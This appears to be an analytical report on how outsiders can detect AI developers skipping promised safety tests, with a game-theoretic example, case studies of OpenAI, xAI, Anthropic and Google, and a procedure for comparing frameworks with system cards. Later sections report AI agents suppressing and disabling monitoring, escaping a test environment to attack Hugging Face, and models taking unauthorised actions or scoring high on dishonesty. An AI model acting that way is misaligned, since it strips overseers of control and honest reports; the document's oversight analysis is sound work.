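# Detecting and sanctioning AI developers that skip promised safety tests

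## Safety commitments, private test results and the temptation to skip

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The major ones have made public safety commitments, which are promises to test new models for dangerous capabilities and to act on what they find by adding safeguards or holding a model back. Most of these commitments began as voluntary, but two legal regimes now rely on them: the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California statute in force since January 2026.

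AI developers run most of the tests themselves and decide how much to publish, so a rival, regulator or customer checking whether a developer kept its promises starts from evidence the developer selected. Anyone designing a check on these promises has to work out who could notice a skipped test, how reliably they could do so, and what the developer would then lose.

### What developers test, and what they publish

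A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help someone do serious harm, or do it without help. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most developers focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously. Testers give the model tasks from the harmful activity, or safe substitutes for them, and compare its performance with a level considered dangerous. OpenAI's biological tests, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), cover five stages of making a biological threat, from the first idea to release, including tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. The more familiar kind of safety test checks that the model refuses harmful requests, but a model that refuses reliably can still have dangerous knowledge, which is available to anyone who gets around the refusals.

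Much safety testing happens inside the companies, Business Standard reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have also tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). But most outside evaluators get no more access than an ordinary user, and when a developer does grant more, it has a large say over the timing, the scope and what gets published. Outside evaluators also often have little time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

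Most of the public record is in two kinds of document. The first is the safety framework, a standing document in which the developer sets out its risk thresholds, tests and safeguards. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, sorts the testing promises in these frameworks by whether they cover the risks to be tested, the trigger for a test, the method, the involvement of outsiders, disclosure, or the action a given result requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, has two danger levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before deployment, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development. OpenAI itself decides whether it has kept these promises, since an internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards suffice and management makes the final decision, as the technology news site The Decoder notes.

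The other document is the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results. Some are very long, such as Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, which has more than two hundred pages according to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026). The paper examined nine companies that sell access to models and found that seven publish numerical safety results.

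Companies still keep much information about their safety tests private. Brundage and colleagues mention the precise conditions of a test, whether its conclusion carries over to other settings, and whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Companies rarely publish substantive threat models (their accounts of how an attack would unfold), which is reasonable for weapons because the details could help an attacker. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that models a company uses only in-house face limited outside oversight. New laws do require some private reports to regulators, so a regulator may know things that a rival does not. A company's safety rules can also be partly private. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is the public summary of a separate document that the company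 maintains under the European code.

### Five ways to break a testing promise

A developer that has promised a test can break the promise in any of these ways:

1. It does not run the test.
2. It runs the test late, or runs only part of it.
3. It runs the test on a different model from the one it releases.
4. It runs the test and hides the result.
5. It changes the rule first, so that the promise no longer covers what it is about to do.

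Economists distinguish hidden actions, where outsiders cannot see what someone did, from hidden information, where they cannot see what someone knows. Skipping a test, running it late or running only part of it is a hidden action, while withholding a result is hidden information. To address a hidden action, outsiders need proof that a particular event took place at a particular time. That proof is of little use when a developer has run the test but withheld the result, because outsiders then need a way to make it reveal what it found.

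Late or partial tests are hard to judge because the promise itself may be loosely worded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that frameworks differ in how often they call for tests and in how much margin they leave between a test and the danger threshold. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. A developer under that pressure may complete only part of a test and still have a defensible argument that it followed its own framework.

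Testing a different model from the one released involves both hidden action and hidden information. A company can retrain a model after the test, or change what it serves under the same name, and only the company knows whether the tested and released versions match. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine companies they studied gave outsiders a way to check. Only Anthropic named a fixed version that it had tested and that customers could call, but some of the dangerous-capability scores were the highest across several internal versions. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers call dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card does not link these names to the dated versions. DeepSeek kept a single name, deepseek-chat, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. One person did the study's scoring and a co-author audited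 the evidence, so individual scores could shift a little. The study shows that outsiders could not tell from the public record whether a company had tested one model and sold another, but it is not evidence that any company did so.

Scientists have long tended to leave studies with unwelcome findings in the file drawer. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, also uses the phrase "file drawer" and would have developers declare any unreported runs on earlier versions. Outsiders cannot tell from a missing report whether the developer hid a result or never ran the test. The same uncertainty applies to the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, which Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

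Changing the rule first is neither a hidden action nor hidden information in the strict sense, since the new text is public, but few readers will compare two versions line by line. Zhu compared versions of the frameworks of seven of the twelve developers that publish one, and checked whether each developer's own changelog or announcement would have let a reader identify each material change. Of 392 material changes that came with some account, 252 (64%) failed a strict standard, which requires the account to show that the commitment changed and in which direction. Under a lenient standard, which also accepts a mention of the general type of commitment, 30% failed. Among changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it out of the framework. Google DeepMind, for instance, once tied a threshold to AI speeding up research to about twice its earlier rate. It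 later dropped that figure in a revision, and described the capability levels as "sharpened" in the announcement.

These numbers should be read with caution because language models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and the author was the only human coder. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. Weakening a commitment is not always a breach, since a developer may have learned that an old test was useless. A revision is suspicious when it comes just before the developer does something the old text ruled out.

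### Why a sincere developer might still skip

Testing takes staff, computing power and time, and a bad result can cost a developer far more than the test. In September 2026 OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope, CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A month earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had disclosed preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. The monitoring it added increases computing overhead by about 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A competitor that never tested for such problems would have had no results prompting it to withhold a model or add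 monitoring.

The argument that this makes safety work a collective action problem goes back to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote when all three were at OpenAI. In such a problem, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party expects to do better by defecting. Defecting here means breaking a commitment while others keep theirs, mainly by skipping a promised test. One company cuts its safety work to move faster, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others then cut theirs to catch up. They all end up in roughly the places they would have held anyway, but with more dangerous products.

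This argument rests on two assumptions, which Askell and colleagues state openly. One is that moving first brings an advantage, though they concede that latecomers do better in many markets. The other is that companies care only about profit, which they call a worst case and do not believe. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that developers do sometimes accept the consequences of a bad result. Drug companies also gain from speed, but they have not kept cutting safety to outpace each other. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe products expensive for the firms that sell them. On that view, the severity of the problem depends on payoffs that outsiders can change.

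### A running example

The payoffs in the following example are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them from real companies. In each release cycle, the period from one major model to the next, a developer earns 10 if all developers test, 14 if it alone skips, 6 if all skip and 4 if it alone tests. The gain from skipping, g, is 14 − 10 = 4, and the surplus from joint testing, c, is 10 − 6 = 4. Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each has a counterpart in the example.

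| Factor | What makes cooperation more likely | Counterpart in the example (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | More confidence that others will test | The probability p that the rival tests |
| Shared upside | More value when everyone tests | 10 |
| Low exposure | A smaller loss from testing alone | 4 |
| Low advantage | A smaller reward for skipping alone | 14 |
| Shared downside | A worse outcome when everyone skips | 6 |

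Suppose two developers choose whether to test or skip in a single round. If the rival tests, skipping earns 14 and testing earns 10. If the rival skips, skipping earns 6 and testing earns 4. Skipping earns more in either case, so both developers skip and each earns 6, although each would have earned 10 if both had tested.

With these payoffs, more trust between the developers makes skipping more tempting in a single round. A developer that puts probability p on its rival testing expects 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p from testing and 14p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 8p from skipping. The advantage of skipping is 2 + 2p, which is positive for every p and grows as p rises. Trust helps only once the payoffs change. If customers punished a lone skipper enough to cut its payoff from 14 to 9, skipping would earn 6 + 3p, and testing would be the better choice whenever p exceeded two thirds. So a regime that only builds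 goodwill between developers would not make testing the better choice in this example, but goodwill could help if the regime also lowered the reward for skipping alone.

That reward falls only if somebody notices the skipping. The detection rate, q, is the chance that, within one release cycle, observers flag a developer that skipped a test. (Askell and colleagues use the same letter for one company's trust in another.) The false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that they wrongly flag a developer that did test. A penalty that follows a flag also falls on honest developers with probability f, so it gives developers a reason to test only to the extent that q exceeds f. If observers flagged every developer, q and f would both be 1, and the penalty would not deter skipping.

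The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a developer gives the next release cycle relative to the present one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next cycle counts as 9 now. A developer with a high δ cares about how rivals might respond later, so repeated play can support cooperation that a single round cannot. A developer that expects the next model to decide the race has a δ near zero and is in effect playing the single round described above. Askell and colleagues make a similar point about very rapid progress, which they think could make a repeated game more like a single round.

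They also admit that a choice between cooperating and defecting is too simple. Companies can invest in safety to varying degrees, some may fall short without intending to, and an unclear agreement may leave no "bright line" for others to respond to. In the example, a vague promise can both lower q and raise f.

### More than two developers

Going by Zhu's count of published frameworks, the market has twelve developers. If each monitored all the others, there would be 132 monitoring relationships, compared with two in a market of two developers, and each would require expertise and money. The four payoffs for two developers do not cover mixed cases, such as three of the twelve skipping tests. The single-round argument applies to those cases only if skipping still benefits a developer more than testing, which seems likely as long as speed wins customers.

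The chance of at least one false alarm also grows with the number of developers. If f is 5%, an illustrative figure, and errors are independent, the chance that observers wrongly accuse at least one developer in a given cycle is about 10% when there are two developers and both tested. With twelve, it is about 46%. A rule under which one accusation ends cooperation for all would then not last long, even if every developer kept its word.

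Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some companies take part in audits, the responsible ones bear the expense while the public remains exposed to the companies with the weakest safety practices. The developer that earns 4 for being the only one to test is in the same position as those responsible companies.

With more developers, it also becomes harder to tell who relaxed their tests first. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). If there are only two companies, each can blame only the other, but with twelve, a developer that relaxes its tests can blame a second company, which can blame a third. Developers release systems at different times and announce many of their rule changes only in part, so an outsider may be unable to reconstruct the order of events, and a company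 that retaliates against a real breach can look like the one that started it.

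## Writing a commitment so that a breach can be recognised

An outsider can recognise a breach by comparing what a developer did with what it had promised at the time. This works only if the promise specifies the event that triggers testing, the tests, the model version, the deadline, the threshold, the required response, who decides disputes, and how the developer dates and announces amendments.

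### What goes wrong when an element is missing

A good trigger for a testing commitment is an event that outsiders can see, such as a release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, which is easy to check. But it covers incremental updates only if their capabilities have risen unexpectedly and significantly, so OpenAI has to judge an update's capabilities before it knows whether the testing rules apply.

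Google has a similar clause, which promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The article reports findings by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. In February 2026 Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the group that the existing evaluations applied because the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that it had run further safety evaluations. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model, but Google has not confirmed this. If Google had promised to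 name the exact versions it tested and served, outsiders would have known which model Deep Think was running on and whether that model had been tested.

A commitment that lists tests also has to specify their settings. MASK is a benchmark that measures how often a model contradicts its own beliefs. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* page reports a MASK dishonesty rate for the xAI model of 47% with reasoning switched on and 63% with it off. Under a 50% limit, the model would pass with reasoning on and fail with it off. The version of the test matters too, since xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists a test called "MASK-Rectified". Results can also change after publication. The changelog of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) shows that the company corrected its MASK result five days after the card's original date. A commitment should therefore specify whether a corrected score can reopen a release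 decision.

A precise deadline makes even a small breach visible. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary safety framework. In October 2024, it disclosed in the log that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step, although it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Counting days was enough to identify the missed deadline, but the quality of the tests was harder to judge because a developer can run every test on its list and still get low scores by running them badly.

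Thresholds expressed in words can be read in more than one way. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, one threshold was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, about five weeks later. The clarified threshold still has no test score, so outsiders rely on the company to judge when a model has crossed it. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

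The required response has to be an action. In a later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its specific commitments do not cover, but no outsider could show that it had failed to consider a pause.

When it is unclear whether OpenAI's framework covers a model, the internal group that judges the company's safeguards decides, and OpenAI's leadership appoints that group's members. At Anthropic, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on what the policy means. Anthropic also promises to commission an outside review of its procedures about once a year, but that review could come months after a disputed release.

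### GPT-5.3-Codex and the "ambiguous" condition

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as its first model at the High level for cybersecurity. A table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the safeguards required at that level. For large-scale deployment inside the company, they include safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developer's intentions. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place. If so, OpenAI may also have broken SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

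OpenAI's reply relies on a different column of the same table, the one that describes the risks at this level. One of those risks arises when strong cyber capabilities occur "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to take a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls the company's wording "ambiguous" and explains that OpenAI meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

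The text favours the watchdog's reading, since the column of required safeguards contains no such condition. An appendix also lists a lack of autonomy among the claims OpenAI can make to show that its safeguards are sufficient. On that reading, OpenAI has to demonstrate low autonomy to meet the requirement and cannot use low autonomy as a reason to skip it. But it also makes some sense to read the two columns together, as OpenAI does, because a safeguard exists to address a risk, and a second table lists a misalignment safeguards report as the response to long-range autonomy.

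Even if OpenAI's reading is right, outsiders cannot easily check whether the condition was met. OpenAI conceded in the card that it has no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. It wrote that the model's performance in simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", but the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in one test by Irregular, an outside security company. OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which reviews activity after the fact, would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

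The Midas Project's best argument is that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before releasing the model. OpenAI instead published its clarification in the model's system card. This argument does not depend on how one reads the table. California's Attorney General would not tell Nolan whether there was an investigation. In July 2026, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

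### Grok Code Fast 1 and the 50% limit

In August 2025 xAI published a framework that made deployment conditional on a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", as quoted in the critical post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. About a week later, by Gallagher's account, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9% according to xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025).

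Gallagher treats this as a plain breach and describes xAI's defence as a claim that the limit did not apply to a coding model. xAI was vaguer in the card. It did not mention the limit, and argued that the result did not "pose serious concerns" because it had designed the model for coding and did not expect wide use as a general assistant. Yet earlier in the card, xAI said it had run most of its usual safety tests because people could use the model for general chat. It is hard to justify running a test for that reason and then discounting the result because few people will use the model that way.

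xAI's position has some merit, because it ran MASK without the software that lets the model use tools and edit files, so the score does not directly measure how the model behaves when coding. Gallagher replies that a model acting on its own poses a greater risk of loss of control, so a coding agent deserves more caution. Whichever argument is right, the score was 71.9% against a limit of 50%, and the quoted condition has no exception for coding models. This is the clearest breach of the three disputes, because xAI published both the limit and the score. However, the promise was voluntary, and no law required xAI to keep it. The company's next framework, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), is dated 31 December, the day before SB 53 took effect.

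### Anthropic's two frameworks

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it cited the RSP as an example of the practices the law would formalise. But shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its requirements and kept the RSP as "our voluntary safety policy".

Two months later Anthropic removed the RSP's central pledge. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead. The new version also introduced a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

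Gallagher objects that the detailed promises now have no legal force, while the legally binding document defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. She argues that an auditor who checked Anthropic against this compliance framework would probably find that it had complied, because the framework is easy to satisfy. Anthropic says that the RSP covers what it considers best practice, which may go beyond the law or differ from it, and that separate documents keep the policy focused on the most severe risks. This reason for separating them is sensible, since a company that could be fined for missing any voluntary goal would have a reason to set fewer. But the separation also allowed Anthropic to drop the pause pledge without amending the compliance framework.

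Anthropic had argued that SB 53 would stop companies from abandoning such commitments "quietly". It dropped this one openly, publishing the new text and its reasons. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. Gallagher classes Anthropic's case as changing the rules and xAI's as ignoring them.

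### Why amendments defeat a test of compliance

A developer that can rewrite its promise at any time can always make the promise match its conduct. In the running example, which uses illustrative numbers, a developer that skips a test while the others run theirs earns 14 instead of 10. If it first deletes the promise to run that test, it still earns 14, but an observer who checks its conduct against the current framework finds no breach. The detection rate, q, is then zero for that developer, however careful the observer is.

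SB 53 leaves this route open. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, summarised the law to Nolan as requiring a company to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it, "changing it as needed". Anthropic requires its board to approve amendments and says it will publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect. That prevents secret changes, but a new rule could still take effect on the same day as the release it permits.

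Some amendments are sensible responses to a breach, but an observer cannot tell which ones by reading the new text. After its tests ran three days late, Anthropic extended the testing interval from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality work. That may well be true, but a developer that found the deadline inconvenient would have made the same change and could have given the same reason.

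A developer could address this by promising that the framework in force when testing begins will govern that model until release. The developer could still weaken its promises for later models, but customers and regulators would find out before those models were released. It should also announce which promises an amendment weakens, because Zhu found that most developers' accounts of their changes do not make clear whether they strengthen or weaken the promises.

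### Fixed rules or flexible ones

According to Gallagher, the policy analyst Dean Ball argues that AI changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards, so people who understand the technology should lead, and SB 53 is arguably stronger for not prescribing standards. Anthropic's experience gives this some support. The company found that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance, and that fixed lists of controls for future models were "overly rigid". A specific commitment can also test the wrong thing. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that the MASK benchmark has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, so xAI could have stayed within its promised MASK limit without making a catastrophe much less likely.

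Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original RSP, makes a more troubling argument. According to Gallagher, he wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding those capabilities could have forced a costly slowdown. He does not believe this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but people interpreting a test result have a reason to play it down if the required response is disruptive enough. Anthropic adds that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe.

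The same pressure is also an argument for fixed rules. A developer that wants to avoid a burdensome response can misjudge the result under a fixed rule or reinterpret the rule under a flexible one, and outsiders will find the reinterpretation harder to prove. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to restore its pause commitments. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI takes a middle position, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow, but that other developers may use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Gallagher agrees with Ball that policymakers should not write the technical standards, but she does not want the companies to write them either. She points to American accounting, where an independent board sets the standards under a federal regulator.

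Most arguments for flexibility concern which tests and safeguards to use. They give a developer little reason to be vague about which model version it tested, when it finished testing or who settles a dispute. The developer can still replace an outdated test, as long as it announces the replacement before seeing the model's results. Promising to pause is harder, because a fixed promise may be too costly to keep and a flexible one may never constrain anyone. A developer unwilling to promise a pause can at least promise a smaller response that it will carry out, such as publishing the test result and its reasons for going ahead.

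### A vague commitment rewritten

Here is an invented promise of a familiar kind: "We will evaluate significant new models for dangerous cyber capabilities and apply appropriate safeguards." The checkable version below is only an illustration, and its numbers are not recommendations.

1. Trigger: this commitment applies each time we offer a new or changed model to customers, whatever we expect them to use it for.
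2. Tests: we will run the three cyber tests named in our public annex, using the test versions, tools and number of attempts listed there, with reasoning both on and off.
3. Model version: we will test the exact version we release and publish its identifier. If we retrain it, we will repeat the tests.
4. Deadline: we will finish testing at least 14 days before release and publish every score on the day of release.
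5. Threshold: the model crosses the threshold if it solves 40% or more of the tasks in any one test, in either mode.
6. Response: if the model crosses the threshold, we will not release it until our safeguards block at least 95% of the attacks in the annex.
7. Disputes: an outside reviewer named in the annex will decide within 10 days whether we have met these terms, and we will delay the release until then.
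8. Amendments: we will publish any change 60 days before it takes effect and identify each promise that it weakens. No such change will apply to a model that we have begun to test. We may add tests or lower the threshold in clause 5 at any time.

Clause 1 would have ruled out xAI's argument about coding models, and under clause 7 someone outside OpenAI would have decided what "in conjunction with" meant. A drawback of the 60-day notice is that a developer that finds a flaw in a test must keep running it for two months, though it can add a better one immediately. Anyone could check the notice period from publication dates. Clause 3 is much harder to check, because a customer who sees a published identifier cannot tell whether the model behind it is the one the developer tested.

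## Finding skipped tests from public documents and insider reports

An outsider who suspects that a developer skipped a promised test can look for evidence in what the developer publishes and in what its staff are willing to reveal. Most accusations so far have started with published documents. A watchdog group or journalist compares a safety framework with a system card, finds something missing and asks the company about it.

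### A procedure for outsiders

The comparison sounds easy, but someone who does it carelessly will accuse companies of skipping tests that they ran. These steps keep what an outsider knows apart from what the outsider suspects:

1. List the promised tests. Copy each promise word for word, with its trigger, deadline and exceptions, and save a dated copy of the whole document.
2. Match the promises to each release. Write down the release date, the exact model version and the framework in force that day, then look for each promised test in the system card and its later revisions.
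3. Note what is missing. Write "no published result" rather than "no test", and include near misses, such as a result for an earlier version.
4. Ask the company whether it ran the test, on which version, on what date, and where the result is.
5. Record the answer in full, with its date, and mark any question it leaves open. A refusal to answer also goes in the record.
6. State what remains unknown, including any explanation that would clear the company.

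Outsiders need to save copies of developers' web pages because developers edit them. ConductAtlas (2026), an outside tracker, keeps copies of OpenAI's page about its Frontier Governance Framework. Each copy has a timestamp and a hash, a string of characters that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters it. In early September 2026, the tracker detected that OpenAI had removed a reference to an article on a security incident and added a reference to its safety overview of a new model. The promises are in a separate PDF, so outsiders need to save that too.

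Dates alone are sometimes enough to show that a company missed a commitment. Gallagher notes that xAI published a reasonably complete framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. In other cases, the company confirms that it did not run a test. In 2023, several companies made commitments to the White House that mentioned testing whether a model could replicate itself. A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to run such tests. Meta confirmed that it did not test specifically for self-replication, but said it did assess autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor. Whether that is an adequate substitute is open to dispute.

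### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations, including those under California's SB 53. The framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offense, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI says it estimates these risks using tiers, which describe what a model could do or help someone do.

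In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. OpenAI had made three major releases since May: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, none of the three system cards mentions a tier or has a section corresponding to any of the four categories. Applying the procedure to GPT-6 Astra gives this record:

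| Risk category | Tiers in the framework | What OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Three | No tier, but a Critical rating under its Preparedness Framework | Whether OpenAI treats Critical as Tier 3 |
| CBRN weapons | Three | No tier, but evaluations under the Preparedness Framework | Which tier the results imply |
| Harmful manipulation | None defined | No tier | Whether OpenAI assessed this risk before release |
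| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | No tier, but comparisons with an earlier model | Whether OpenAI assigned a tier |

OpenAI has not defined tiers for harmful manipulation and calls its approach to that category exploratory, although Forlini describes the framework as having tiers from one to three in every category. So at most nine tiers are missing across the three releases, rather than twelve.

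OpenAI told Fortune, which published Forlini's article, that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer framework explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. This account of how the two documents relate is reasonable and consistent with what OpenAI wrote when it published the newer framework, but it leaves open whether OpenAI ever assigned the tiers. The Midas Project also points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so the older document cannot replace the newer one for that category.

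The system cards do not include the tiers, as anyone can check. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke a promise. In the framework's chapter on risk assessment, OpenAI promises to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable", to review them before accepting the remaining risk, and to document why that risk is acceptable. That chapter does not require it to publish the tiers. The law may require more. According to TensorFeed, SB 53 requires developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment before deployment. A summary could meet that requirement without using the word "tier", but one that omitted loss of control altogether would be hard to defend, because OpenAI names loss of control as one of the four risks.

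The missing tiers are weak evidence that OpenAI skipped a test. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports tests relevant to loss of control. In realistic browsing and office settings, it found the model significantly less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned actions such as making unauthorised transactions or getting around controls. However, this comparison does not place either model in a tier, because a model can behave better than its predecessor and still be dangerous.

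The missing loss-of-control tier matters most. OpenAI's examples of a Tier 2 model include one that can find and exploit gaps in monitoring systems. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents (models that carry out tasks with little human direction) it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Those agents may not have run on GPT-6 Astra, and one behaviour would not establish a tier. Still, an outsider could reasonably ask OpenAI which loss-of-control tier it gave Astra, when, and who approved it.

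### What California has done since

California has since sued OpenAI, apparently over a different matter. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the company on 30 September. The California Attorney General's Office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it also continues to monitor the AI industry's compliance with California laws. Bonta sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had violated the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. Press accounts of the complaint mention neither SB 53 nor the missing tiers.

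The complaint is still useful evidence of how much outsiders can learn from what a company publishes. It alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If those numbers are right, someone who read everything OpenAI published would have known about roughly a third of the incidents. Skipped tests differ from incidents during tests, but a company has similar reasons to keep quiet about both.

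Even an investigator with legal powers may not get much information. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas largely with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep cooperating.

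California could also make the next missing tier easier to judge. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. In carrying out the law, the state must decide how detailed the frameworks should be. If it required each framework to list the results the developer will publish for every model, an outsider could identify an omission without interpreting a phrase like "where appropriate and practicable".

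### Google's Deep Think update

Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode on 12 February 2026, and the updated mode scored far higher than Gemini 3 Pro on a test of abstract reasoning. Google first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied. In response to a follow-up, it added that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

Both answers can be true, because Google may have thought the old evaluations were enough and run more as a precaution. But in Gallagher's account, Google did not name the additional tests or give their dates or results. Someone following the procedure would go back and ask Google whether it finished them before 12 February and which model it tested.

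If the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, the higher score presumably came from how Google ran the model, for instance by letting it reason for longer. The old evaluations would then cover the right model, though perhaps in a weaker setting. Google's promise, however, refers to an increase in performance, whether or not the underlying model has changed. Google could fairly answer that a test of abstract reasoning does not measure dangerous capabilities, but that is also a reason to run the tests that do measure them.

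If, as Gallagher suspects, the mode was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, people used that model for a week before Google announced it and published its model card. Google could still have finished testing the model before 12 February. In that case, it would have published the card late and described the product inaccurately, but it would not have skipped a test.

The account of Google's replies also comes from the Midas Project, which made the accusation. It would be fair to record that Google reports additional tests, and that their content, dates and results are unknown. The public evidence is consistent with a skipped test, an unpublished result, a test of the wrong model, or no breach.

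### What company scorings measure

Comparing documents case by case is slow, and watchdogs tend to pay most attention to famous models. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a paper from a 2025 AI ethics conference, Wang, Huang and colleagues instead scored the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments against the same list. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses (external red-teaming), then searched for what each company had published up to the end of 2024.

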